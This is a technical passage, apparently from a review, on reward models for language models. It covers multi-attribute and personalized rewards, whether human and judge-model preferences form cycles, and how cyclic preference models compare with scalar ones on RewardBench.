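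Ratings can also be too coarse. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) adds direct comparisons of the HelpSteer2 responses. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

For HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators gave each of 40,476 pairs of responses one overall preference, on a scale from −3 to 3, and explained it in a sentence or two. For programming pairs, the guidelines told them to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, so a single label could reflect all three. A scalar model trained only on these programming labels chose the correct program in 54.8% of JudgeBench's coding pairs, while one trained only on science and mathematics labels did so in 66.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the benchmark rewards only correctness, while their labels also reflect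 style. If annotators had rated correctness and style separately, a developer could have given style a weight of zero.

### How ArmoRM combines 19 scores

Fixed weights are too rigid for a model that must handle both math problems and dangerous requests. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArmoRM, which instead sets the weights separately for each prompt.

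Wang and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry reward model, froze it, and fitted a linear layer that predicts 19 attributes from its final internal state. The ratings came from eight datasets and included the five HelpSteer attributes, five from UltraFeedback, five qualities of code and one safety label. They rescaled all the ratings to between 0 and 1. No response had all 19 ratings, so the loss skipped the missing ones. They kept HelpSteer's helpfulness separate from UltraFeedback's because people had rated the first and GPT-4 the second, under different guidelines.

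A small network called a gate then reads the model's internal state at the end of the prompt and outputs 19 weights $g_i(x)$, which are nonnegative and sum to one. The final reward is

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r_i'(x,y),$$

where $r_i'$ is an attribute score after a correction for verbosity. The gate learns from ordinary comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss, while the rest of the model stays frozen. Nobody has to specify that safety matters more for a dangerous request, since the gate can infer it from which responses people chose. It adds almost no compute, because the model processes the prompt anyway.

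The correction is necessary because most of the attribute scores rose with verbosity. A gate with only nonnegative weights can't cancel a bias that runs through most of its inputs. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each attribute:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}.$$

ArmoRM chose each $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected score had zero Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, with verbosity across UltraFeedback. For Pearson correlation, the right value would be the covariance of the uncorrected score and verbosity divided by the variance of verbosity, which is the slope of the line that best predicts the uncorrected score from verbosity.

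Suppose λ for helpfulness is 0.6. A long response with a helpfulness of 0.70 and a verbosity of 0.80 gets a corrected score of 0.70 − 0.48 = 0.22. A shorter one with scores of 0.60 and 0.50 gets 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30, so it ranks higher. The correction penalizes useful detail along with padding. It removes the correlation between helpfulness and verbosity only for the reference data, and the relationship may differ in responses written by a policy trained on the reward. The need for a correction also depends on the ratings. In HelpSteer2, where people gave the ratings, helpfulness and verbosity had a correlation of only 0.06.

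ArmoRM's final score is a sum, so a developer can see how much each attribute contributed to it. This explains the final score only if the attribute scores measure what their names suggest, and an uncorrected honesty score might have partly measured length. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the internals of reward models, compared ArmoRM with a scalar Skywork model of similar size. It measured how far through each network the gap between two responses' rewards first reached half its final size. In the Skywork model this happened about 90% of the way through for every type of comparison, while in ArmoRM it happened earlier on average and varied much more from pair to pair. *reward-lens* attributes the difference to ArmoRM's separate scores and gate. But the two models also had different training data, and the result doesn't show that any score measures what its name suggests.

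No fixed list of attributes suits every prompt. Rubric-ARM, the joint-input system from Xu and colleagues, writes new criteria for each prompt. The criteria help explain the judge's choice, but the judge outputs only a verdict on the pair, so a developer has no separate scores to reweight. If a judge checked each response separately and counted the criteria it met, the count would be another weighted sum.

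### Finding attributes in ordinary comparisons

Attribute ratings are scarce, while datasets of overall preferences are large. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, try to extract attributes from the overall preferences. Their Decomposed Reward Models rely on the fact that a scalar reward model's last layer computes $r(x,y) = w \cdot \phi(x,y)$, where φ is the network's internal state and w is a list of learned weights. The predicted preference therefore depends only on w and the difference

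$$z = \phi(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - \phi(x, y_{\text{rejected}}).$$

Luo and colleagues computed these differences for 550,000 comparisons and applied principal component analysis (PCA) to them. PCA finds the direction in which the differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Each direction can serve as w in a new reward. A network whose internal state has 4,096 numbers yields 4,096 rewards, and Luo and colleagues used the first 100.

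Some directions seemed to match recognizable qualities. With a 2-billion-parameter model, one direction scored the preferred response higher in 96.4% of humor comparisons, compared with 69.0% for a single trained reward. Another did best on storytelling and creative language. But these are the best results out of 100 directions on the test data, so the same directions would probably do worse on new examples. Luo and colleagues did not inspect each direction to find out what it measures.

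PCA also makes little use of the preference labels. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses turns z into −z, which lies along the same line, so reversing every label would produce the same directions. PCA finds the main ways responses differ, which may not be the differences people care about.

Luo and colleagues justify PCA with an approximation to the Bradley–Terry loss, although they caution that the two methods are not equivalent. The approximation actually points the other way. For a small reward gap u,

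$$\log \sigma(u) \approx -\log 2 + \frac{u}{2} - \frac{u^2}{8}.$$

They assume that the differences z average to zero, so the u/2 term vanishes. Among directions of equal length, the likelihood is then highest where u varies least, while PCA puts the direction with the most variation first. The first direction still did about as well as a trained reward on the benchmarks, possibly because the network was already a reward model and its internal states may differ most along the direction it uses to compute reward.

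The labels matter more when the method adapts to a user. It measures the loss $L_i$ of each direction on a few of the user's comparisons and sets the weights to

$$k_i = \frac{e^{-L_i}}{\sum_j e^{-L_j}},$$

so a direction with a loss of 0.3 gets about 1.5 times the weight of one with a loss of 0.7. With five examples of each type of preference, this raised the smaller model's average accuracy from 71.4% to 90.0%. But 100 random directions, weighted in the same way, reached 84.8%. Most of the gain on this model therefore came from fitting weights to examples of the preference being tested, which the single reward could not do.

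### Weights for individual users

Reward factorization learns the attributes and each user's weights together. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, give user u the reward

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lambda_u^{j}\, \phi^{j}(x,y),$$

where the base rewards $\phi^j$ are the same for everyone and the weights $\lambda_u^j$ belong to one user. The training data form a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. The method first approximates this table with a few patterns that many users share, then adjusts the base rewards and weights with the Bradley–Terry loss. In one dataset, more than six base rewards brought little further improvement.

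The data don't determine a unique set of base rewards. Replacing two of them with their sum and difference, and adjusting everyone's weights to match, leaves every prediction unchanged. The base rewards therefore have no inherent labels. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the responses at each end of a base reward's scale, and it suggested labels such as "Informal vs. Formal".

Once the base rewards are fixed, a new user only has to answer enough questions to estimate J weights. The method picks pairs of responses for which the user's preference is most uncertain given the answers so far. Answers to 15 questions chosen this way were as informative as answers to more than 40 questions chosen at random.

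Few datasets have many people judge the same pair of responses, so Shenfeld and colleagues mostly trained on simulated users. In one dataset, a language model played 84 users, each with two traits such as a liking for concise answers. They then tested the resulting base rewards on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer first compared 15 pairs of responses, which set that person's weights on the base rewards. The volunteer then compared 15 more pairs, each containing a GPT-4o response and a version of it adapted to that person. The volunteers chose the adapted version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. This is good evidence that a few base rewards learned from simulated users can capture some of the differences between real people.

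### Why a weighted sum cannot form a cycle

For a given prompt and user, all these methods apply the same weights to every response, so the weighted sum is a scalar reward and cannot represent cyclic preferences. This remains true with more attributes, a more complicated gate, or another formula that reduces a response's scores to one number, such as taking the lowest. ArmoRM can rank responses differently for different prompts, and reward factorization can do so for different users, but each still produces a single ranking for a given prompt and user.

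Different users' rankings can still combine into a majority cycle, as they would if the three sets of weights in the table at the start belonged to three people. Unlike GPM, reward factorization can show whose preferences produced the cycle, because it keeps a separate ranking for each person. It could also give each of the three people their favorite response, but a developer who has to give everyone the same response has no clear winner.

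One person's preferences can form a cycle if the weights change with the pair, as in the cyclic datasets that Zhang and colleagues built from UltraFeedback, or if the scores themselves depend on the alternatives. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) uses HelpSteer2's ratings to define different preferences for a system to follow, and has a language model score each attribute when shown all the responses at once. A's correctness score could then be higher when A is shown with B than when it is shown with C. Scoring the responses two at a time could therefore give a cycle, although scoring all three together would still give a ranking.

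### Letting the attributes vote

Voting on the attributes instead of adding them up also removes the restriction. The labeler in the original example did this by choosing whichever response was better on most attributes. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, turn the rule into a statistical model. Each item has three scores. In every comparison, the model adds random noise to the difference in each score, and the item that comes out ahead on at least two of the three wins. If $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are A's chances of winning on each score, then

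$$P(A \succ B) = p_1p_2 + p_1p_3 + p_2p_3 - 2p_1p_2p_3.$$

In the running example, A leads B by 1 each on correctness and safety and trails by 2 on clarity. With logistic noise, A's chances of winning the three attributes are σ(1) = 0.73, σ(1) = 0.73 and σ(−2) = 0.12, so it has a 58% chance of winning the majority vote. B against C and C against A have the same three gaps in a different order, so those preferences are also 58%. Adding the gaps would give a tie, but the vote ignores the size of A's deficit on clarity. Tripling all the scores reduces the effect of the noise and raises each preference to 91%.

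Makhijani and Ugander prove that three scores per item are enough to represent a preference loop of any length, with each preference as close to certain as desired. Three scores can also match any set of win probabilities among three items, but not every possible set among five items.

Models that give each item one random score can also produce cycles if the items' scores have different distributions, as some sets of dice show. In a set of four by the statistician Bradley Efron, each die beats the next two thirds of the time, and the last beats the first equally often. However, when the scores are independent, the weakest preference in a cycle can never exceed 75%, however long the cycle is.

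### What a concave likelihood would guarantee

A cyclic model can be harder to fit than the Bradley–Terry model. Fitting means maximizing the log-likelihood, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to the observed choices. The Bradley–Terry log-likelihood is concave when each item has its own adjustable score. Any local maximum of a concave function is also its global maximum, so an algorithm that keeps increasing the log-likelihood will approach the best possible fit.

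Makhijani and Ugander prove that no model that gives each item a vector of adjustable numbers, and computes every win probability from the two items' vectors by one fixed formula f, can both produce a cycle and guarantee a concave log-likelihood. The theorem covers their own model and the blade-chest model. A short version of the proof averages the three comparisons in a loop. Suppose f(A, B), f(B, C) and f(C, A) are all above one half. The average of the first vectors in these comparisons is m = (A + B + C)/3, and so is the average of the second vectors. If log f were concave, then

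$$f(m,m) \ge \big[f(A,B)\, f(B,C)\, f(C,A)\big]^{1/3} > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

But f(m, m) compares an item with an identical one, so it must equal exactly one half, which is a contradiction.

The theorem doesn't apply to every model that can represent cycles. A model with a separate adjustable score for each pair has a concave log-likelihood, although it can't predict preferences for pairs missing from its training data. The log-likelihood is also concave if the vectors are fixed and only the matrix that combines them is adjustable, as in Duan and colleagues' formula.

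The theorem also matters less for language models than for game ratings. A neural reward model has many nonlinear layers, so its log-likelihood is not concave in the network's weights even under Bradley–Terry, and choosing a scalar reward does not guarantee that training will find the best fit. The guarantee does apply when a developer freezes the network and trains only a final scalar layer, or estimates a new user's weights from fixed base rewards. When the base rewards and weights are learned together, the log-likelihood is not concave, even though each user's preferences are transitive. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the results of this joint training varied considerably without careful initialization.

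A lack of concavity does not always cause trouble in practice. Makhijani and Ugander fitted each of their cyclic models five times and reached nearly the same likelihood each time. When the two models had the same number of parameters, the majority voting model predicted preferences between jokes better than the blade-chest model, but they did about equally well on elections.

### Overlapping ratings, costly labels and chosen weights

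Attributes with different names can measure almost the same thing. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.943, so either rating accounts for about 89% of the variation in the other. A weighted sum that includes both nearly counts one quality twice. Overlap distorts a majority vote even more, because two overlapping attributes out of three would usually vote together and decide the result. The extra ratings may also help little in predicting overall preferences. In HelpSteer2-Preference, a model trained on helpfulness alone did slightly better on RewardBench than one trained on all five attributes.

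Good ratings are expensive because they take many annotators. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues hired about 1,000 annotators and had an average of 3.4 people rate each response on five attributes, or about 34 ratings for every pair of responses. They discarded around half of all the annotations. Even then, agreement varied widely between attributes. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it was 0.79 for helpfulness and correctness, 0.55 for verbosity, and 0.43 for coherence and complexity. Coherence ratings also did little to separate good responses from bad ones, because most responses were coherent and the average rating was 3.6 out of 4.

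Someone also has to choose the weights. To train language models, Wang and colleagues combined the ratings as 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence, because these weights best separated the chosen and rejected responses on RewardBench. The benchmark's labels therefore influenced the reward. ArmoRM's gate learns the weights from overall preferences instead of having them set by hand, so it inherits whatever compromises those preference labels contain. Reward factorization leaves the choice to each user, but users have to answer questions first and may not want the same weights for every prompt.

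## Do preferences really form cycles?

Researchers created the cycles in the tests of GPM and HRC by changing the criterion from one comparison to the next, so those tests don't show whether people and judge models produce cycles on their own. They sometimes do, but an apparent cycle can have several causes, and a preference model should reproduce cycles from only some of them.

### Four causes of an apparent cycle

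One person may use different criteria for different pairs. Suppose responses A, B and C score 1, 2 and 3 for correctness and 3, 2 and 1 for clarity. A reader picks the clearer response unless the other scores at least two points higher for correctness. This reader picks A over B and B over C for clarity, but C over A for correctness. The reader would make the same choices again, so a model meant to predict those choices should reproduce the cycle.

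A group can produce a cycle even if every member has a consistent ranking, as in the earlier example of three people. A preference model meant to predict how a majority of the population would choose should reproduce this cycle, unless it appears only because the developer happened to ask three particular people.

Cycles can arise by chance when responses are nearly tied. Someone who can barely tell three responses apart will sometimes choose A over B, B over C and C over A, then choose differently the next time. The right prediction for each pair is about 50%, which a scalar reward can already represent.

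Finally, a judge model may favor whichever response comes first. If A comes before B in one comparison, B before C in another, and C before A in a third, its choices will form a cycle even if all three responses are identical. This cycle is a measurement error, and a preference model should not reproduce it.

### Evidence from individual people

Singh and Davidov cite Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) and three studies from 2008 to 2021 as reporting cyclic patterns in people's choices. They also note a debate over how common these patterns are, citing critical papers from 1985 and 1992. All of this work predates ChatGPT, so it can't settle how people choose between a chatbot's answers.

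The debate is hard to resolve because noise alone produces many cycles. Suppose someone's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with A beating B 60% of the time and B beating C 60% of the time. A then beats C 69% of the time. If this person judges each pair once, the chance of a cycle is

$$0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.31 + 0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0.69 = 0.22.$$

A person with perfectly transitive preferences would therefore appear to have cyclic preferences more than a fifth of the time. To show that a cycle is real, a study has to present the same pairs repeatedly.

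Many preference datasets for language models can't show whether preferences form cycles. HelpSteer2 has only two responses per prompt, and a cycle needs at least three. InstructGPT's ranked lists can't record a cycle in one person's preferences, and neither can ratings on a single scale. Duan and colleagues report widespread intransitive relationships in data from elections, social choice and online games, but game results reflect the players' strengths and weaknesses rather than anyone's preferences.

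### How often majorities form a cycle

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) study groups whose members each have a consistent ranking. They prove that when no pair is tied, a scalar reward can match the majority's choice on every pair if and only if those choices contain no cycle.

They also prove that it is enough to look for cycles of three, because every longer cycle includes three items that form one. Suppose A beats B and B beats C in a longer cycle. If C beats A, these three form a cycle. If A beats C, removing B leaves a shorter cycle, and repeating the argument eventually leaves a cycle of three.

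Their main result on cycles concerns m labelers who each rank n responses. In the simplest version, every labeler picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. With at least three labelers,

$$P(\text{at least one cycle}) \ge 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. As the number of responses grows, a cycle somewhere among them becomes almost certain.

Most sets of three responses still have a consistent order. Three labelers produce a majority cycle among A, B and C only if their rankings are A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, or the same three rankings reversed. That happens in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or 5.6%. But 64 responses contain 41,664 sets of three, so we should expect about 2,300 cycles among them if all combinations are equally likely.

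Completely random rankings are unrealistic, so Liu and colleagues extend the result to the Luce model, in which some responses are better than others. Each response $i$ has a positive weight $\lambda_i$. A labeler builds a ranking from the top down, picking each response from those that remain with probability proportional to its weight. The same bound holds if the weights stay between two fixed positive limits, but its constants depend on those limits and on the number of labelers.

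However, a scalar reward can represent this population perfectly. Whichever of responses i and j the labeler picks first ranks higher, and the other responses don't affect the odds between these two. The share of people who prefer i to j is therefore

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j},$$

which is the Bradley–Terry formula with a reward of $\log \lambda_i$. The cycles in the theorem must come from asking a limited number of people.

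For example, weights of 4, 2 and 1 for A, B and C mean that 67% of the population prefers A to B, 67% prefers B to C, and 80% prefers A to C. The population has no cycle, but a three-person panel drawn from it has a 2.5% chance of producing one. A large enough panel would recover the population's order. Liu and colleagues conclude that RLHF with a reward model will fail to represent human preferences effectively. Their theorem supports only the narrower conclusion that, with enough responses, a scalar reward will almost certainly disagree with the majority of a small panel on some pair.

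Real populations can still have cycles if they contain groups with different tastes. Liu and colleagues simulated random mixes of the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% of the mixes produced a majority cycle. Asking more people would not remove these cycles. But the simulation treats every mix of opinions as equally likely, and two people drawn from such a mix would agree on which of two responses is better only 57% of the time on average. InstructGPT's labelers agreed 72.6% of the time, which suggests cycles are probably rarer in practice.

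### Cycles in judge models

Developers often use a language model in place of human labelers, so cycles in its preferences can end up in the training data. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges on the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares chatbots' answers. For each instruction, the judge compared answers from three chatbots in pairs. It saw each pair twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the resulting probabilities.

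The table shows the percentage of instructions with non-transitive verdicts, both with and without treating probabilities between 47.5% and 52.5% as ties.

| Quality of the three chatbots | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, no ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between all three | 3.98 | 0.25 | 21.37 | 1.12 |
| One ahead, two close | 5.96 | 1.24 | 22.48 | 0.25 |
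| Two close, one behind | 3.98 | 0.99 | 22.86 | 1.86 |
| All three close | 8.45 | 2.86 | 20.87 | 1.99 |

The higher figures are poor evidence against scalar rewards. With the tie rule, Xu and colleagues count a verdict as non-transitive if A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C. A Bradley–Terry judge can produce this result. If A has a 52% chance of beating B, and B has a 52% chance of beating C, both results can count as ties. But A must then have a 54% chance of beating C, which is just enough to count as a win. Without the tie rule, only cycles count, and they occur on less than 3% of instructions.

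Most of these cycles also involve order effects. When the three chatbots were close in quality, GPT-4-Turbo produced 23 cycles. In 22 of them, at least one of the three verdicts changed when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. Only one cycle occurred among the 217 instructions where all three verdicts stayed the same. But greater consistency between the two orders doesn't guarantee fewer cycles. Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason before judging raised the number of instructions with stable verdicts from 217 to 301, but it also raised the number of cycles from 23 to 47.

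A low rate of cycles also doesn't show that a judge is good, since a judge that always picks the longer answer is perfectly transitive. GPT-3.5-Turbo changed at least one verdict on more than 96% of instructions when the order of the answers was swapped, yet it rarely produced a cycle once Xu and colleagues averaged the two orders. They suggest that fixed biases other than position bias, such as a bias toward long answers, drove the averaged verdicts.

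Cycles were rarer still in overall results. Xu and colleagues found no cycle among 20 chatbots when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions. They found one when they used a single verdict for each pair, in random order. Both judge models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Several consistent orderings in one model

A judge model may also be inconsistent because it switches between several consistent rankings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this idea on seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models compared pairs of options to choose the funnier joke, the larger American city, the isotope with the longer half-life, or the person a self-driving car should sacrifice. The last task came from the Moral Machine experiment, which collected human answers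 to such dilemmas.

Each task had 50 items, or 1,225 pairs. The models judged every pair repeatedly under four versions of the prompt and in both orders, with the options labeled by random letters.

Chawla and colleagues first tested whether a single ordering with noise could explain the choices. They used a condition called strong stochastic transitivity, which says that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C, whichever is more frequent. Any model that gives each item one score and adds independent noise with the same distribution to every score must satisfy this condition. They measured how far the choices fell short of it and compared the result with 1,000 datasets simulated from a single true ordering.

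For nearly every combination of model and task, the violations were larger than noise could explain. They remained when the researchers fixed the prompt and the order of the options, so changes in prompt or order can't fully explain them.

But preferences can violate strong stochastic transitivity without forming a cycle. In the earlier example of five labelers, A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B always beats C. Strong stochastic transitivity would require A to beat C every time, yet the majority still ranks them A, B, C. Chawla and colleagues do give an example of a cycle, in which GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Their test statistic combines cycles like this with milder violations.

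They then fitted a model that mixes up to five orderings:

$$P(i \succ j) = \sum_{k} \pi_k \left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik} - \theta_{jk})\right].$$

For each choice, the language model behaves as if it picks ordering $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. With probability $\alpha_k$, it then answers by coin toss, which represents cases where it can't or won't choose. Otherwise, it follows a Bradley–Terry model with scores $\theta_{ik}$.

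Chawla and colleagues calculated an effective number of orderings, which is 2 for two equally common orderings and about 1.4 if one accounts for 90% of choices and the other for 10%. Across the 28 combinations of model and task, this number ranged from 1.00 to 4.89 and was close to 1 in nine. For human answers to the Moral Machine dilemmas, it was 2.57. The most common ordering, with a weight of 59%, favored children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, favored law-abiding and high-status people such as doctors and executives.

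The researchers also tested the mixture on pairs left out of the fitting. In most cases, it predicted the choices at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ordering, even when they added the same coin-toss noise to the single ordering. The gains were largest for half-lives and moral dilemmas, and small or absent for city populations and jokes.

This is good evidence for models richer than a single scalar reward, but it doesn't show that those models need to represent cycles. Every ordering in the mixture is a scalar reward. If a mixture contains only two orderings without noise, for example, the majority always follows the more common one, so cycles can't occur. The mixture can still predict better than a single ordering by getting the strength of each preference right. Chawla and colleagues didn't compare it with a cyclic model such as blade-chest or GPM, so their results don't show which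 predicts better. If their explanation is correct, a developer might do better to learn several scalar rewards, as reward factorization does for different users.

Some of the orderings are also wrong. Denver is the 19th-largest American city, but DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked it 3rd out of 50 in two of its orderings and 41st in the most common one. A developer would want to remove this confusion from the training data rather than reproduce it.

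The mixture doesn't explain every inconsistency either. Gemma 4 31B had only one ordering on the moral dilemmas, yet its choices violated strong stochastic transitivity more than noise would predict. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish multiple orderings from noise that affects several items together, and that they have no independent evidence that the orderings exist inside the models.

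### How to test for cycles

A developer can measure cycles directly by collecting judgments on all three pairs from a set of three responses to the same prompt. If the responses are equally good and a labeler chooses at random, the three judgments have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 equally likely outcomes. Six of these give a ranking, and the other two are cycles (A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse). Noise alone therefore produces cycles 25% of the time.

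This is also the highest rate that a single ordering can produce if the judgments are independent and satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Let p be the chance that A beats B, q the chance that B beats C, and t the chance that A beats C, with p and q both at least one half. The chance of a cycle is

$$pq(1-t) + (1-p)(1-q)\,t.$$

This rate never increases as t rises, and t must be at least as large as both p and q. If p is the larger of the two, the rate is highest when t = p, where it equals p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. The table shows the rate for some typical cases, using the Bradley–Terry model for the rankings.

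| True preferences among the three responses | Chance of a cycle when a labeler judges each pair once |
|---|---|
| All equally good | 25% |
| Ranking, each response beats the next 60% of the time | 22% |
| Ranking, each response beats the next 73% of the time | 13% |
| Ranking, each response beats the next 88% of the time | 3% |
| Cycle, each response beats the next 67% of the time | 33% |
| Cycle, each response beats the next 73% of the time | 41% |

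A rate well above 25% would be strong evidence of real cycles, but a lower rate doesn't rule them out. If a fifth of the sets have real cycles with 73% majorities and the rest have clear rankings with 88% majorities, the overall rate is only about 10%. A dataset with no real cycles and moderately close rankings could produce the same figure.

Repeated judgments can separate these cases. With 25 judgments of each pair, a real cycle with 67% majorities will show up in the majority verdicts 88% of the time. Equally good responses will still appear to form a cycle 25% of the time, because the majority of 25 coin tosses is as random as a single toss. The developer therefore needs to estimate how many cycles noise would produce in this dataset. One way is to fit a scalar reward to each set of three responses, simulate the same number of judgments from it, and count the cycles in the simulated majorities.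 After repeating the simulation 1,000 times, the developer can check whether the real data contain more cycles than almost all the simulated datasets.

How the developer collects the judgments determines which causes the test can identify. The same labelers should judge all three pairs repeatedly without seeing their earlier answers, and each pair should appear equally often in both orders. If a cycle keeps appearing in one person's choices, that person's preferences are probably cyclic. If it appears only in the pooled choices of several people, the cause is disagreement between them, and a second panel can show whether the cycle exists in the wider population.

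## Do richer models predict preferences more accurately?

A fair comparison of output forms requires training each one on the same data, starting from the same base model. Zhang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues each did this with about 80,000 preference pairs from the Skywork-Reward collection. The richer models usually scored higher than the scalar ones, but mostly by about a point, and the benchmarks can't show whether the ability to represent cyclic preferences contributed to the gain.

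### A baseline that moved by five points

*RewardBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark of prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected response. A model gets a pair right if it ranks the chosen response higher, and its overall score is the average of its scores in four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Both groups of researchers tested models built on Gemma-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

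| Model | 2B, Zhang | 2B, Huang | 8B, Zhang | 8B, Huang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 74.85 | 79.76 | 90.56 | 90.46 |
| GPM, one plane | 80.33 | 80.99 | 91.37 | 91.14 |
| GPM, two planes | 80.43 | 80.79 | 91.60 | 91.08 |
| GPM, three planes | 82.29 | – | 91.86 | – |
| GPM, four planes | 81.00 | – | 91.90 | – |
| HRC, one plane | – | 82.20 | – | 91.84 |
| HRC, two planes | – | 81.78 | – | 91.99 |

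The most impressive result comes from Zhang and colleagues' tests, in which the 2B GPM scored 7.4 points higher than the 2B Bradley–Terry model. Huang and colleagues then trained the same kinds of model with the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data. Their GPM scores were within a point of the originals, but their Bradley–Terry model scored almost five points higher than the original. In the chat category, it scored 81.6, compared with 67.3 for the original. Against this stronger baseline, the 2B GPM leads by only 1.2 points, so most of the original gap probably came from poor training of the scalar model.

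The temperature τ may be responsible. Huang and colleagues divided the scores of all three kinds of model by 0.1 during training, while Zhang and colleagues mention this setting only for GPM. Without the division, a scalar model can still represent the same preferences by learning rewards ten times as large. But the division makes each training step change the predicted probabilities more, which could matter when training lasts only two passes. This is a guess, and the two setups may have differed in other ways.

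On the 8B model, GPM beats a scalar reward model by 0.6 to 1.3 points and HRC does so by about 1.5, so the two sets of results agree closely. The upper figure for GPM slightly overstates its lead, because it comes from the best of four sizes, while only one scalar model was tried.

### Counting items on RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 is harder. In five of its six subsets, the model must pick the one correct response from four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. The sixth subset, Ties, has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. For the 2B model, Huang and colleagues report averages of 55.93 for Bradley–Terry, 55.32 and 56.40 for GPM with one and two planes, and 57.63 and 57.12 for HRC.

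For the 8B model, the table shows numbers of correct items, calculated from the reported percentages and the subset sizes that Malik gives. The Focus subset tests whether a model prefers answers that stay on topic.

| Subset | Items | Bradley–Terry | GPM, one plane | GPM, two planes | HRC, one plane | HRC, two planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 307 | 316 | 321 | 325 | 323 |
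| Precise instructions | 160 | 55 | 54 | 53 | 56 | 52 |
| Math | 183 | 118 | 114 | 106 | 110 | 112 |
| Safety | 450 | 417 | 415 | 415 | 418 | 417 |
| Focus | 495 | 450 | 466 | 464 | 469 | 471 |
| Ties | 102 | 75 | 73 | 75 | 76 | 76 |
| Average of the six percentages | | 70.10 | 70.08 | 69.69 | 70.95 | 70.67 |

HRC's score on the Ties subset rose from 73.53% to 74.51%, which is one more item out of 102. Huang and colleagues single out this subset as evidence that HRC can handle equally good answers without ranking them arbitrarily. But every Ties percentage they report corresponds to a whole number of items out of 102, which suggests that they measured plain accuracy. Plain accuracy doesn't show whether a model gives equally good answers similar scores. The official Ties score also checks whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

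HRC's real gains are in factuality and focus, where the one-plane version got 37 more items right than Bradley–Terry, but it got eight fewer right in math. GPM also got more items right in total than Bradley–Terry (16 more with one plane and 12 more with two), but its average was no higher because every subset has the same weight in it. One math item therefore counts 2.7 times as much as one focus item.

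With subsets of this size, the standard error of an average near 70 is about 1.2 points, more than HRC's lead of 0.85. That figure overstates the uncertainty about the lead because both models answered the same items, but an exact calculation would require knowing which items they disagreed on. The gain in focus is too large for the choice of items to easily explain. Bradley–Terry missed 45 focus items and HRC missed 26, and even if they never missed the same one, the difference would be more than two standard errors.

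Training is also partly random, because it depends on the order of the data and the starting values of the new layers. Repeated runs would show how much this matters, but the results tables in both papers give one figure per model and no confidence intervals. Some results suggest that it matters a good deal. The one-plane GPM beat Bradley–Terry by 16 focus items on the 8B model but lost by 26 on the 2B model. Huang and colleagues' eight versions of HRC on the 8B model, including those with a feature removed, range from 69.98 to 71.25.

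There is still a reasonable case that HRC has a small advantage. The two HRC models have the highest averages of the five models in the table, and the same is true with the 2B base model. If the output form made no difference, the chance of this result would be one in ten on one base model and one in 100 on both. This assumes that Huang and colleagues tuned all the models equally carefully, but HRC has more settings to tune, such as the clipping limit and the weights of its two parts.

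The advantage is small compared with the gains possible from better data and training. Malik reports a score of 73.1 for Skywork's original scalar model, which started from the same Llama model and used an earlier version of the same data, about two points more than either HRC model in the table. Skywork-Reward-V2, also a scalar model of the same size, scored 84.1.

### Why these benchmarks cannot reward a cycle

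A scalar reward model could in principle get a perfect score on both RewardBench and RewardBench 2 by giving each chosen response a reward of 1 and each rejected response a reward of 0. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), each RewardBench 2 case outside the Ties subset has one chosen response and three rejected ones. No label compares the rejected responses with one another, so the labels can't form a cycle. In the Ties subset, all the correct answers can have a reward of 1. A better scalar model could therefore match any advantage that a model capable of representing cycles has on these benchmarks.

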